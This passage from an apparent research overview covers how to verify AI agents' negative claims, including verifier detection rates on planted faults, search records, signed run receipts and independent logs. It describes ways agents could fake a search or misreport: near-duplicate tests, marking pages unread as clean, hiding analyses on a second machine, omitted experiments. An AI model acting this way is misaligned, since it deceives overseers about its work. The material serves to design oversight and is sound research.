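| Find a link | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 | 0.0006 |
| Find no link | +0.005 | −0.050 to 0.060 | 0.855 |

Both agents did what they were asked to do. The second agent's 95% interval includes the first agent's estimate, so their results conflict less than they appear to from the p-values. The second agent's 90% interval, about −0.041 to 0.051, extends past 0.045, so its result fails an equivalence test with bounds of ±0.045.

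But an effect of 0.045 is tiny. If the smallest effect that matters were 0.2 (one point on the scale for every 50 nmol/L), both intervals would lie well inside the range of effects too small to matter. The two agents would then reach the same verdict with an equivalence test, despite their opposite instructions. This works only if someone else sets the range before the analysis. An agent that can choose the range, or try many analyses and report one, can still reach a predetermined answer.

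### Measuring a search with planted faults

In a search for errors, the equivalent of statistical power is the share of known errors that the search finds. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) measured this share in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* for systems that check the work of AI agents. Their own system, Sauron, looks up each claim in the log of the agent's actions or in the files and data the agent left behind. For example, Sauron rejects an agent's claim to have emailed a report if it cannot retrieve the source cited for that claim.

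The researchers planted faults in 637 records of an agent's work as a personal assistant and paired each with a clean version. The last column below shows how often a verdict of "no fault" would be wrong if half of all records contained a fault, calculated from their results.

| Verifier | Planted faults detected | Clean records flagged | "No fault" verdicts that would be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
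| Sauron | 97% | 2% | 3% |
| Autorubric, with the full action log | 84% | 13% | 16% |
| Gandalf, with the full action log | 74% | 7% | 22% |
| Gandalf, without the log | 52% | 43% | 46% |
| Autorubric, without the log | 51% | 68% | 60% |

Autorubric normally sees only the agent's final response, and a "no fault" verdict from it would be less reliable than a coin toss. Arbiter does better by the same calculation. When it reviewed programs by GPT-OSS-120B, 68.6% of which were correct, about 4% of the programs it accepted failed the official tests.

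These figures apply only to faults like the ones tested. A verifier that is good at finding planted faults may still be poor at finding those that agents produce on their own. On a separate set of real agent errors, Sauron again did better than the other systems but missed many of the errors.

Ruling out faults can also be expensive. Sanayei and colleagues note that excluding a whole category of error may require reading the entire log, and on the real errors Sauron cost about twice as much as Gandalf. When Sauron runs out of budget, it counts every unresolved requirement as unmet. This rule is cautious for quality control, but if used as a reward, it would treat an inconclusive check as a failure by the agent. The researchers suggest using such verifiers as rewards but have not yet trained an agent that way.

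### Records of what an agent searched

An equivalence test or a measured detection rate means little if the agent did not carry out the search it describes. A search record should at least distinguish finding nothing from failing to look. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a set of design rules for business agents, separates an empty match, where a lookup worked and found nothing, from a lookup error. For example, if a database times out, the agent must not report that a facility has zero capacity. An empty match counts as a negative finding only if the source covers the question well enough.

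*Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026) describes a certificate for one kind of negative search, used to check whether an agent failed to fulfil an obligation by a deadline. The software issues the certificate only if the search covered the whole supplied record, every page has a negative review and the record includes the deadline. A single positive or uncertain review blocks it. The certificate does not cover actions that never entered the record.

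Missing experiments are hard to see in a finished report. In *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, Waks and Glocker (2026) gave 18 AI judges eight study packages, each with one planted flaw. When the flaw was a contradiction within the package, such as unequal budgets for the methods compared, 16 to 18 judges flagged it. Only one noticed that a required results file was missing, and two noticed that the study did not say how it had split its data. The judges had no list of what the packages should contain, so these results reflect what can be detected from a finished package more than the judges' ability. No judge declared a flawed package sound, and most of those that missed a flaw declined to decide.

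Waks and Glocker propose that a person approve a list of planned runs before the work starts. If the list has 24 runs and 20 succeed, the report must account for the other four. Repeating a run does not lengthen the list. Such a list would have exposed the four experiments missing from Claude Fable 5's project.

Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, built a working version for simulated trades between AI buyers and sellers. They signed a list of 30 runs before any started, and each run produced a signed receipt. When they withheld one receipt, the verifier returned "inconclusive" on whether the set was complete. It also returns this verdict when the data are too noisy. In one experiment, the estimated benefit of a safeguard was 37.6, with a 95% interval from −34.2 to 109.3, and the verifier treated it as neither a success nor a null result. Producing the receipts added 0.021% to the time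 spent running the models. However, the same operator controlled all the signing keys, so the prototype would not stop an operator determined to cheat.

It also matters who writes the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented case in which a firm requires a person to authorise every external email its agent sends with an attachment. For one email, the authorisation server has no matching entry, which proves a violation only if the server's log is complete for that period. For another, the server has lost the log for the relevant hour, so an auditor cannot decide. Signatures can show that nobody altered a log's entries, but they cannot reveal an action that the agent never logged. Zhao and colleagues therefore compare the agent's log with one that the agent does not write, such as the mail server's delivery record.

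### How an agent could fake a search

An agent rewarded for the number of tests it runs can run a thousand almost identical ones, and an agent rewarded for time or length can work slowly or write more. Penalising length is also risky. When Deng and colleagues applied a length penalty throughout training, results were good at first as answers got shorter. But as the median length fell further, from 17,200 to 12,900 tokens, the share of faulty programs for which the model found a counterexample fell from 62.3% to 59.1%.

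An agent can also write "nothing found" on every page without reading any of them. Developers can detect this by planting errors in the document. If they hide five at random in a long document and the agent reads only half of it, the chance that it sees all five is about 3%. But rewarding the agent for finding planted errors would encourage it to learn what they look like, and it could then look only for those. Developers would have to keep changing the errors and make them resemble real ones.

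Waks and Glocker warn that an agent rewarded for claims that satisfy its approved plan may propose narrow studies that are easy to complete. For example, a claim that a ten-line function has no bugs may be true and well supported but useless. They recommend setting the task in advance and judging its scientific value separately from whether the agent followed the plan.

Zhu and Chang acknowledge that no system of receipts can detect a run that someone kept out of the log. An agent with access to a second computer could try many analyses there and register only the one that gives the desired null result.

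Even a complete and accurate log doesn't establish whether the agent's ideas were good. The agent in Kirgis and colleagues' study that rejected six designs for a detector could have recorded every run faithfully, and its claim that no such detector could exist would still have been unsupported. A log can show what an agent tried and how well each test worked, but not the approaches that nobody thought of. An agent should therefore get credit only for a negative verdict about what its search covered, such as "these six designs did not work on this data".
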